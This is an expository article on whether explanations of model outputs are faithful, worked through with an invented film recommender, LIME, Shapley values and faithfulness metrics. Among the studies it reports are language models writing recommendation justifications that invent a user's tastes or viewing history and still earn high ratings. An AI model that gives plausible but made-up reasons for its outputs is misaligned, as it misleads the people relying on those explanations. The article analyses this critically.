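# Faithfulness of Model Explanations: Inputs, Effect Directions and Internal States

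## How models score and rank items, and how their outputs are explained

Explainable artificial intelligence studies how to tell people why a machine-learning system gave a particular output, such as a prediction that a patient has flu or a streaming service's ranking of one film above another. An explanation is faithful when the reasons it states are the factors that produced the output. Checking this for a real system is hard, partly because the engineers who built the system can't look up the reasons.

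### Models, scores and rankings

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. An input might be a patient's blood glucose, or a 1 if a person finished a particular film and a 0 otherwise. The function contains weights, which determine how strongly one quantity affects the next. To train the model, engineers run it on many past cases, measure how far its outputs are from what happened, and use a program to adjust every weight in the direction that reduces the error. When the adjustments stop, they have a trained model.

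A recommender uses a trained model to choose items for a person. It computes a score for every candidate item, then sorts the items from highest to lowest score to produce a ranking.

The social network X publishes the code of its "For You" feed. According to the accompanying documentation (X, 2026), the system first collects candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers, then removes duplicates and old posts. A neural network (a model with many layers of simple connected units) uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of fifteen different reactions to each post, from a like to a report. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed number, positive for a like or a repost and negative for a block or a mute, and adds the results to get the post's score. After a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by an author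 who appears repeatedly, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the highest-ranked ones.

A score like this predicts a user's behaviour, which is different from what the user would say they care about. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values and then compared their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them.

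Many models also compute intermediate quantities between the inputs and the score. When X's system searches for posts from strangers, it first condenses the user's features and history into an embedding, a list of numbers that it can compare with a similar list for each post. The embedding is a latent state, meaning the model computes and uses it but nobody supplied it as an input. It has no labels, so describing part of it as "interest in football" is an interpretation that could be wrong.

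### A film recommender with three inputs

The following recommender is invented, and small enough to check with pencil and paper. It has three yes/no inputs for each user:

- D is 1 if the user usually finishes documentaries.
- L is 1 if it is late evening.
- S is 1 if the user's recent viewing sessions have been short.

The model computes one latent state from L and S, z = max(L, S). This state is 1 if it is late, recent sessions were short, or both, and 0 otherwise. The label for z is "wants something short".

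Two films compete for the top place. Film A is a 50-minute documentary, and its score is D + 2z. Film B is a long space drama with the score 2.5D − z. Two users open the service:

| | D | L | S | z | Film A: D + 2z | Film B: 2.5D − z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| User 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Film A ranks first for both users, by a margin of 1.5. Both see the same line under its title: "because you watch documentaries".

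### Why weights do not read as reasons

Anyone can read the film recommender's weights, because there are only a few terms and each one has a name. For example, the 2 in film A's formula means that wanting something short adds two points to the film's score.

Large networks have neither advantage. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) attributes the difficulty to how they are made. Engineers design the rules of training, and training then adjusts billions of connections until the network performs the task. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many unrelated functions. The research paper behind that article, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), calls the weights and internal signals of such models "not directly comprehensible", so there may be no short explanation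 of what a single weight does.

Publishing a feed's code doesn't show why its network makes a particular prediction. In January 2026, X released a version of its feed code without the fixed numbers that multiply each predicted reaction. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out the omission. X added the numbers in an August release, according to Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public*. Outsiders can now work out how much a predicted reply counts relative to a predicted block. But they can't use these numbers to find out why the network gives, for example, a 4% chance that a user will reply to a post, because the numbers are applied only after the network has made that estimate.

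### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

One option is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with a few terms. OpenAI researchers tried to extend this idea to language models by forcing the vast majority of the weights to zero during training, so that each neuron keeps only a few dozen connections.

One of the researchers' test tasks was to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. They found a small circuit for this task in the trained network. One channel signals that a quotation mark is present, a second signals which type, and a later step copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the network failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. The signal for the type of quotation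 mark is a latent state that a person can read, and there is decent evidence that its label is right.

The paper reports that making weights sparser makes models more interpretable but less capable, and that the method has so far been hard to scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Some recommenders also aim to be readable. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets users see how their own feed is ranked and change the ranking.

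The more common approach is to leave the model unchanged and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or model produces after the fact. Its main appeal is that it works on any model, but the explanation can misdescribe the model. This mismatch can't occur when the model is a short formula, because the formula is itself the explanation.

Readable models can also be used to test post-hoc explanation methods, because the features they use are known. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, then counted how many of those words a post-hoc method recovered. Their own method, LIME, recovered more than 90%.

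### What explanations look like

An attribution gives each input a signed number for its contribution to the output. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

A rationale only names inputs, either as a set or in a sentence such as "Because you watch documentaries." It contains no numbers and doesn't show what the model did with the inputs it leaves out.

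Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have led to a different output, as in "had you not watched X, we would not have recommended Y". *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) applies them to pairs of items. The method looks for a small set of items in the user's history whose removal would put the lower-ranked item above the higher one, and the explanation names that set. Anyone with access to the recommender can check the explanation by removing those items and running the recommender again.

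The last form of explanation is free text. *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026) notes that services increasingly use large language models to write justifications for recommendations, and that evaluating this text remains a critical challenge. This is difficult partly because a language model can write a fluent reason for a recommendation without any access to the system that produced the recommendation. More broadly, Varasteh and colleagues say that much recent work on explaining recommendations has become disconnected from the logic of the recommendation algorithm.

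### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, produces attributions. The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and the idea is that a complicated function may look simple close to one particular input. It goes like this:

1. Take the input to explain and break it into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
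2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts switched off.
3. Run the original model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a short linear formula to the recorded outputs, with the close copies counting most. The coefficients of the formula are the attribution.

For user 1 in the film example, S is already 0, so only D and L can be switched off, which makes four copies. Film A scores 3 with both inputs on, 2 without D, 1 without L and 0 without either. The formula D + 2L fits all four scores exactly, so LIME gives D a weight of 1 and L a weight of 2.

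No straight-line formula fits all eight of user 2's copies, because switching off L alone leaves z at 1 while S is on, so the score doesn't change. If all eight copies count equally, the best fit is 0.5 + D + L + S, which gives user 2 a score of 3.5 when the true score is 3. If each switched-off input instead cuts a copy's weight to a third, D keeps its coefficient of 1, but the coefficients of L and S drop to 0.5 each. Both fits are legitimate LIME explanations of the same score. They differ only in the definition of "close", which the person running LIME chooses.

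A text with hundreds of words has too many possible altered copies to try them all, so LIME samples some at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the result.

Even so, LIME can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with the image patches LIME picked out. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25.

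### Shapley values: averaging over orders

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. When they are used to explain a model's score, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the score.

The method needs a rule for what it means to leave an input out. The simplest is to replace it with a reference value, here 0. Write v(T) for the score when the inputs in a set T keep their actual values and all the others take the reference value. With n inputs in the full set N, the Shapley value of input i is

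$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what input i adds to the score when the inputs in T are already present. The fraction is the weight given to that case.

The fraction looks arbitrary until one thinks of adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order. It is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before i. So the Shapley value is the average amount that an input adds when it arrives, over all orders of arrival. Three inputs can arrive in six orders, and for user 2 and film A they add the following:

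| Order of adding | D adds | L adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, L, S | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D, S, L | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| L, D, S | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| L, S, D | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| S, D, L | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| S, L, D | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever of L and S comes first switches z on and adds 2 points, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each has a value of 1. For user 1, S is already 0, so it adds nothing in any order, while L always adds 2. The values are therefore 1 for D, 2 for L and 0 for S. In both cases, the values sum to film A's score of 3.

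In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions of this kind with three properties. The attributions add up to the gap between the output and the baseline. An absent input gets zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not go down. The equal-weight LIME fit for user 2 lacks the first property, since it gives 3.5 instead of 3. Lundberg and Lee also found the closeness weights that make LIME's line-fitting return exact Shapley values, and named the resulting family of methods SHAP.

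They tested the idea on people with a puzzle similar to z = max(L, S). Three men answer quiz questions, and the group wins $1 for each question its best scorer gets right. One gets 5 right, one gets 4 and one gets none, so they win $5. Shapley values split this into $3, $2 and $0. Participants who were asked to divide the money themselves came much closer to the Shapley split than to LIME's. This shows that people find the Shapley split sensible, but not that it describes what a model did.

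The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly, because three inputs have 8 subsets and thirty have over a billion. Practical tools therefore estimate the values, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) surveys the many ways to do so. The choice of method can change the explanation a user gets. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), Rawal, Fu and colleagues ran four attribution methods on one neural network's prediction of diabetes for one patient. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients, another standard method, counted it as evidence for diabetes.

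Shapley values also depend on the reference value. SHAP usually replaces a missing input with an average over the data instead of zero. If the film service treated late evening as normal and set the reference value of L to 1, the Shapley value of User 1's late evening would fall from 2 to 0, and the two points would move into the baseline.

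## What faithfulness means, and how it differs from plausibility and truth

LIME and Shapley values can explain the same score with different numbers, and a language model could give a third explanation in plain English. To decide which of these is faithful, we need to define what an explanation has to get right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition researchers still cite.

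The term "reasoning process" is hard to apply because it isn't obvious what a model's reasoning is or how to compare it with a sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg looked at how researchers were testing faithfulness and found three assumptions behind the tests. They describe these assumptions without endorsing them, and all three fail on the film recommender.

Three assumptions fail for the film recommender. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An engineer could replace the recommender with a table of the scores for all eight combinations of D, L and S, which would give every user the same ranking without computing "wants something short". The second is that a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs only when its reasoning is similar. Users 1 and 2 differ in one input and get identical scores, but late evening alone switches z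 on for user 1, while user 2's short sessions would have switched it on even without late evening. The third is that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Late evening adds two points to film A's score if recent sessions were long and nothing if they were short.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think a yes-or-no standard for faithfulness is unworkable. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and a critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to measure faithfulness by degree, so they can say when a method is faithful enough for a particular task or group of similar inputs.

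*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) replaces talk of reasoning with two checkable conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that an attribution's scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model. Validity means that the interventions put the model in situations that occurred during training. If a model wasn't trained on text with words blanked out, its response to such text may reveal little about how it handled the original sentence.

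An explanation is faithful to the extent that its stated reasons agree with the model-supported factors. These are the inputs and latent states that have been shown, by intervention, to affect the output. To intervene on a factor, researchers set it to a chosen value, run the model again and compare the outputs.

### Inputs, directions and latent states

An explanation can be wrong about which inputs the model used, about whether they helped or hurt, or about what the model computed from them. Here are three explanations that the film service could give user 1 for ranking film A above film B:

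| Explanation | Inputs | Direction | Latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You usually finish documentaries, which put film A ahead." | Right | Wrong | None stated |
| "It's late, which put film A ahead, because you want something calm." | Right | Right | Wrong |
| "You want something short, which put film A ahead. We can tell from your short recent sessions." | Wrong | Right | Right |

The documentary habit does affect the scores. Changing D from 1 to 0 lowers film A's score from 3 to 2 and film B's from 1.5 to −1. But film A's lead grows from 1.5 to 3, so the habit was reducing that lead.

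The explanation is right that late evening helped. Without it, z is 0 and film B wins by 2.5 to 1. But the word "calm" is wrong, because z also switches on at midday for someone whose recent sessions were short, which fits a wish for something short much better than a wish for something calm.

The last explanation has the right latent state and effect direction, but user 1's recent sessions weren't short; the time of day switched z on.

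The parts aren't completely independent. An input that had no effect has no direction of effect, so a claim about an input's direction implies that the model used it. Still, an explanation can pass a test that checks only one part, even if it is wrong about another.

### Plausibility, and why ratings don't measure faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on reasons that people have written. It learns to produce what a person might say, but nothing in its training guarantees that the text matches the model it is meant to explain. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with convincing but false reasons, and believes the model used those reasons.

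A faithful explanation can also be implausible. In the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the classifier called an animal a wolf because there was snow in the picture, which is a terrible reason. Anyone who judged explanations by how sensible they sound would rate this one poorly, although it reveals the fault in the classifier.

For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests altogether. Their argument is that people who could check an explanation against the model would already understand the model, and so wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with reasons that people have marked as correct, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show the wrong reasons. (Models small enough to read are a partial exception, since there a researcher can check an explanation against the formula. But that is a check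 against the model, not an opinion about the explanation.)

Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show what the model used.

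Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also object on ethical grounds to training systems to give plausible explanations. People ask for an explanation because they want to understand the decision, but this training teaches the system to persuade them. The two goals conflict directly when the model is wrong.

Two user studies of film recommenders show how much users' ratings of explanations can differ from the explanations' faithfulness. *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender that represents each person as a mixture of five "user types". Each type has a predicted rating for every film, and a person's score for a film is the weighted average of those ratings. In the first phase, 440 students and staff at a Belgian university each rated ten films. The researchers then divided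 them into four groups, and 326 went on to evaluate three personal recommendations each, 978 in all.

One group got no explanations. For the other three, a language model wrote explanations from the user types and their weights, from films the person had liked, or from both. Manderlier and colleagues regard the history-based explanations as unfaithful, because the recommender scores a film through the user types and doesn't directly compare it with films the person liked.

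Participants nevertheless rated the history-based explanations as more transparent than the model-based ones. They agreed more strongly that these explanations helped them understand why they got the film (p = 0.037) and even how the system works in general (p = 0.044). The differences were small or negligible. Judging by their comments, participants found it easier to relate to films they knew, and many found the model-based texts vague.

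The study didn't quite compare true explanations with false ones, though. For the model-based texts, the language model was instructed not to mention the user types' weights, and one of the resulting explanations was that *Forrest Gump* "blends an epic and emotional story". It's hard to see what a reader could learn about the recommender from that. The viewing history was also relevant, since the system worked out each person's mixture of types from their ratings. The history-based texts were unreliable because the language model chose films that resembled the recommended one, without checking whether they had affected that film's score. The study therefore supports a fairly modest conclusion, that a feeling of transparency is poor evidence that an explanation is accurate.

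*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) uses a recommender that finds a path through a network of films, genres and people, for example from a film the user watched, through its genre, to the recommended film. The path records how the system reached its result. A language model wrote explanations for 989 recommendations under 18 conditions, which differed in the information it was given. Fourteen language models then rated the explanations, and 216 people rated a selection from five of the conditions. Both groups rated six qualities, including satisfaction and transparency, on a five-point scale.

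| What the writer received besides the film | Mean rating, people | Mean rating, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reader is a layperson; aim for transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Reader is a layperson; viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave their highest ratings to explanations that a language model wrote without information about the user's tastes or how the system had chosen the film, so it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Both kinds of rater gave their lowest ratings to the explanations written from the real path.

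Some of this preference may have little to do with truth. The path-based explanations were the shortest, at about one sentence, and people tended to rate longer explanations higher (a rank correlation of 0.46). Participants were also judging recommendations meant for somebody else, which made an invented taste harder to spot, and nobody asked them to look for errors. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor language models reliably detect non-factual content, but they infer this from the ratings instead of measuring detection directly. Still, a company could not rely on these ratings to choose a factual explanation style, because the highest-rated style in the study was made up.

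### Truth about the item, the user's tastes and the world

Checking whether the facts in an explanation are true is different from checking whether the explanation is faithful. In *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) give the example of a service that recommends *The Bourne Identity* and explains that it is a spy film, like the James Bond films the user enjoys. All of this may be true, but the explanation is unfaithful if the system uses collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories liked and doesn't look at the content of the films. Their corrected explanation says that users who liked those other spy films also liked this one. It can leave out details, because Maes and colleagues don't require a faithful explanation to be exhaustive.

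An explanation can be faithful to the model even when it is false about the film. If the service's catalogue wrongly lists a film as set in Paris, and the recommender therefore favours it for a user who watches films set there, "We chose this because it's set in Paris" is factually wrong but gives the real reason for the recommendation. Correcting the sentence without correcting the catalogue would make the explanation less faithful.

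Whether an explanation fits the user's tastes is also a separate property. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who watches warm, light-hearted films and is recommended a prison drama. The drama contains hope and redemption, but the explanation praises its realistic depiction of suffering. The paper calls this a preference-inconsistent explanation. It is true of the film, but it gives a reason that the user's history doesn't support or even contradicts.

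To measure the problem, Wang and Liu extract the features that each explanation mentions. They count a feature as inconsistent if the user hasn't praised it, or anything close enough to it in meaning, in past reviews. They tested G-Refer, an existing system that retrieves evidence from a graph before writing. In its explanations of book recommendations, an average of 11.2% of the features were false of the book, but 45.5% were inconsistent with the user's tastes. Wang and Liu's own system, which selects evidence to suit the user, reduced these figures to 9.8% and 16.8%.

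Their measure of inconsistency agrees fairly well with human opinion. They showed each of 450 pairs of explanations to three graduate students and asked which explanation fitted the user's preferences better. The measure matched the majority choice in 74.5% to 84.2% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and in about 93% once they excluded pairs that the students considered tied.

Wang and Liu want to widen "faithfulness" to include this kind of fit. That seems like a mistake, because the two properties can require conflicting explanations. Suppose the recommender favoured the prison drama because of its tag for psychological suffering. The user would then find the faithful explanation wrong-headed, while an explanation about hope and redemption would hide a fault in the recommender. Such conflicts are likely in practice, since the survey of X users found that even a feed that predicts clicks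 well can show people posts that conflict with their values. Wang and Liu's measures can't distinguish faithfulness from fit, because they compare the text with the item's attributes and the user's reviews without rerunning the recommender with the feature removed.

A faithful explanation can also describe a model that is wrong about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses neural networks that other researchers had trained to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The explanations pointed partly to laterality markers, the small labels that show which side of the body is which. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image moved the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the explanations were faithful. The markers have nothing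 to do with the disease, but the positive and negative images came from different sources, and they helped the networks tell those sources apart. The networks' performance fell by about half on images from new hospitals.

Better testing would catch that mistake, but Oh and Jin argue that it can't ensure that a faithful explanation describes the disease correctly, even when the model gets every prediction right. Two such models can compute the same outputs in different ways, only one of which matches how the disease works. Both can have perfectly faithful explanations, so neither accuracy nor faithfulness shows which explanation describes the disease. The film recommender and the table of scores that could replace it are a small example of such a pair.

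They accept that an accurate model can justify believing its predictions. They also consider the reply that scientists could build known causes into the model from the start, but answer that the knowledge would then come from the scientists, not the explanation. A faithful explanation is best treated as a source of hypotheses, which people have to test against the world. For the film service, such an explanation can establish that the recommender computed "wants something short" for user 1, but user 1 may in fact have the whole night free.

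### Which claim an explanation makes

A faithfulness test compares an explanation's claim with the model, so somebody has to decide what the claim is. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the usual definition leaves this open. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim.
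2. Rationales and attributions don't fix their own claims. A rationale can mean that the output depends on the named inputs, or that those inputs are enough to produce it. An attribution can be a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of the inputs by importance, or just a way to pick out the top few.
3. The requirement to represent the model accurately doesn't choose between these claims. The choice depends on what the explanation is for.
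4. The requirement is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the claim.

User 2's ranking shows that the choice matters. Suppose the service says that film A ranks first "because it's late". If this means that the ranking depends on the late hour, it is false, because user 2's short sessions keep z at 1 even when L is set to 0, and film A still wins by 3 to 1.5. If it means that the late hour is enough to put film A first, it is true. Film A beats film B by 2 to −1 when L is 1 and the other two inputs are 0, and the films tie when all three are 0.

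This also explains why established metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight of these metrics in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to try, which response counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. They conclude that the metrics mostly test different claims, rather than testing the same claim more or less well.

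The argument is convincing for bare lists of inputs. But it covers only attributions and rationales, and only those tests that compare a model's scores on different inputs, so it doesn't settle what a claim about a latent state should mean. The second premise is also weaker for written explanations, because a writer can state the claim directly. For example, "The late hour was enough on its own" leaves much less to interpret than "because it's late".

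In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete", and they try to complete it by considering how the reader understands an explanation. Their main example is a classifier with two parts: a selector that highlights some of the words in a text, and a predictor that makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful by construction because the predictor had no other input.

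But the selector can make the decision itself and encode it in the highlights, for example by highlighting the beginning of a text for one answer and the end for another. The words then hardly matter. To test for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. On three two-way tasks, it was right 52% to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. This shows that nothing in the design prevents the predictors from using the positions, but not that they did so.

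They also imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. It then highlights "disappointed", a more plausible reason, and the predictor, which sees only that word, outputs "negative". The highlight meets the old standard but misleads anyone who takes it as the reason for the decision.

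Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people read a causal story into an explanation. On this view, that story determines the explanation's claim. Readers may take a highlight as a summary the system made before deciding, or as evidence it gathered afterwards to support its decision. An explanation has "aligned faithfulness" if it describes the model's causal steps correctly and the model also behaves as the readers' story leads them to expect.

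Shanklin and colleagues agree that a test depends on what people take an explanation to claim, but they ask what justifies assigning it one claim rather than another. They look to the explanation's form, its purpose and any rules that govern it, such as the law on notices explaining why a lender refused credit. This approach has an advantage when readers disagree, for example if one user takes "because you watch documentaries" to mean that the habit was decisive and another takes it as a loose remark about their tastes.

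*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) distinguishes between the evidence a method extracts from a model, which has no meaning by itself, and the interpretation people give it. It warns that when readers attribute human-like intentions to the evidence, an explanation can become more plausible without becoming more faithful.

The two approaches are compatible if people's judgements are used only to decide what the explanation means. The film service could ask users what they think "because you watch documentaries" means. If most of them answer that the habit helped film A beat film B, the service can test that claim by setting D to 0 and running the recommender again. Film A's margin doubles, so the claim is false, however reasonable it sounds.

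## Whether the explanation names the inputs the model used

User 2's late hour and short sessions are each enough to switch z on, so film A's score stays at 3 if an engineer sets only one of them to 0. If the engineer sets both to 0, the score falls to 1. Tests that change one input at a time therefore show no effect from either, even though the two inputs together supply two of film A's three points.

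So whether the model used the late hour depends on what "used" means. There are three common meanings:

- An input is necessary if the output would change without it. The late hour is necessary for user 1's film A score, but not for user 2's.
- A set of inputs is sufficient if it preserves the output when the engineer removes everything else. For both users, D and L together are enough for a score of 3.
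- An input carries a share of the score if some rule for dividing up the score gives it a part. Shapley values give user 2's late hour a share of 1.

Shanklin and colleagues group the eight metrics they rewrote along much the same lines.

### Removing or keeping the named inputs

The two standard metrics for rationales, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text classifiers, measure necessity and sufficiency. Write $s(x)$ for the score on the original input, $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with the rationale R removed, and $x^{R}$ for the input with everything except R removed. Then

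$$\text{Comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{Sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness tests whether the score depends on the named inputs, so a large fall is good. A small fall is good for sufficiency, which tests whether the named inputs can support the score by themselves. Confusingly, a more sufficient rationale therefore gets a lower sufficiency score. In the original version, $s$ is the probability that a classifier gives to its chosen answer, and removal means deleting words. For the film recommender, $s$ is film A's score, and removal means setting an input to 0.

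User 1 is the easy case. Removing D costs 1 and removing L costs 2, so {L} is the more comprehensive rationale. Keeping only L leaves a score of 2 and keeping only D leaves 1, so {L} also does better on sufficiency. User 2 is harder:

| Rationale for user 2 | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {D} | 1 | 2 |
| {L} | 0 | 1 |
| {L, S} | 2 | 1 |
| {D, L} | 1 | 0 |
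| {D, L, S} | 3 | 0 |

{D} does better than {L} on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Both results are correct, because film A's score depends on user 2's documentary habit, and the late hour alone could supply two of the three points.

Deletion and insertion curves extend these metrics to a ranked list of inputs. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked input, then the next, and records the score each time. An insertion test starts with every input removed and restores them in the same order. If $S_k$ is the set of the k highest-ranked inputs, simple versions of the two are

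$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr], \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(x^{S_k})$$

The deletion test checks whether removing the first few inputs in the explanation's ranking quickly lowers the model's score, and the insertion test checks whether restoring them quickly raises it again. Higher results are better on both tests, although some tools report the deletion result as the area under the falling score, where lower is better.

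Suppose an explanation ranks user 2's inputs in the order L, D, S. Restoring them in that order gives scores of 2, 3 and 3, an average of 2.67, and no other order has a higher average. Removing them in that order gives total falls of 0, 1 and 3, an average of 1.33, and no other order has a lower average. This happens because L and D contribute in different ways, so restoring both quickly recovers the full score. To lower the score quickly by removing inputs, the ranking would have to put L and S next to each other or start with D.

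### Checking the numbers in an attribution

An attribution claims more than a rationale, since it puts a number on each input. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats those numbers as predictions. Let $\phi$ be the list of attributions and $I$ the list of amounts by which a test lowers each input. The attribution predicts that the score will fall by $\phi^\top I$, which for yes/no inputs is just the sum of the numbers for the inputs removed. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

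$$\text{Infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

User 1's Shapley values of 1, 2 and 0 predict every fall exactly, so their infidelity is 0. User 2's Shapley values are 1, 1 and 1:

| Removed | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D, L | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D, S | 2 | 1 | 1 |
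| L, S | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D, L, S | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The infidelity, averaged over the seven possible deletions, is 4/7, even though the Shapley values are exact. No other attribution that adds up to film A's score of 3 has a lower infidelity. Giving every input 0.75 produces the lowest infidelity of any attribution, 5/14. But those values add up to only 2.25, and they understate the documentary habit, which always adds exactly one point to film A. No attribution reaches zero infidelity, because three separate numbers can't describe two inputs that substitute for each other.

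Faithfulness correlation asks for less. It takes many sets of inputs of the same size n and checks whether larger attributions go with larger falls:

$$\text{Corr}_{|T|=n}\Bigl(\textstyle\sum_{j\in T}\phi_j,\; s(x)-s(x^{\setminus T})\Bigr)$$

The test covers only whether the attributions track the changes in score, so doubling every attribution makes no difference. Redundant inputs can still produce odd results. If the engineer explains user 2's score by removing one input at a time, the attribution is 1 for D and 0 for L and S. The correlation is then 1 for sets of one input. For sets of two, it is −1, because removing L and S together lowers the score the most, but that pair has the smallest total attribution. For user 2's Shapley values, the correlation is undefined because all sets of the same size have the same total.

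### Redundant inputs and interactions

Inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Redundancy is one kind of interaction, and it makes one-at-a-time tests miss inputs. When an effect requires two inputs together, these tests count the same points twice. For example, if the recommender switched z on only when it was late and recent sessions were short, removing either input would lower film A's score for user 2 by two points. The two drops would add up to four points, but removing both inputs would lower the score by only two.

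One solution is to give the interaction its own number. For yes/no inputs, film A's score equals D + 2L + 2S − 2LS, so an explanation that lists all four terms predicts the result of every deletion exactly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) argues for explanations of this kind in fact-checking. In one example, the name "Rodney" appears in both a claim and the evidence for it. A score for the pair can show that the match supports the verdict, which highlighting each word separately doesn't. These explanations can be long, because thirty inputs form 435 pairs and interactions can involve more than two inputs.

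Another solution is to treat related inputs as one. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for explaining credit refusals. It groups related inputs into factors (several measures of credit history might form one) and computes a Shapley value for each factor. If the film service grouped L and S, user 2's Shapley values would be 1 for D and 2 for the group, and they would correctly predict the effect of every deletion of whole groups. But the explanation wouldn't show which inputs in a group affected the output. User 1 would read "the late hour or your short sessions", although their recent sessions weren't short.

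### Inputs that stand in for others

Suppose the film service also records whether a user's phone is in night mode, and night mode is on exactly when it's late. The recommender has no weight for night mode, so changing it never affects a score. But someone looking through past recommendations could predict film A's score from night mode just as well as from the hour.

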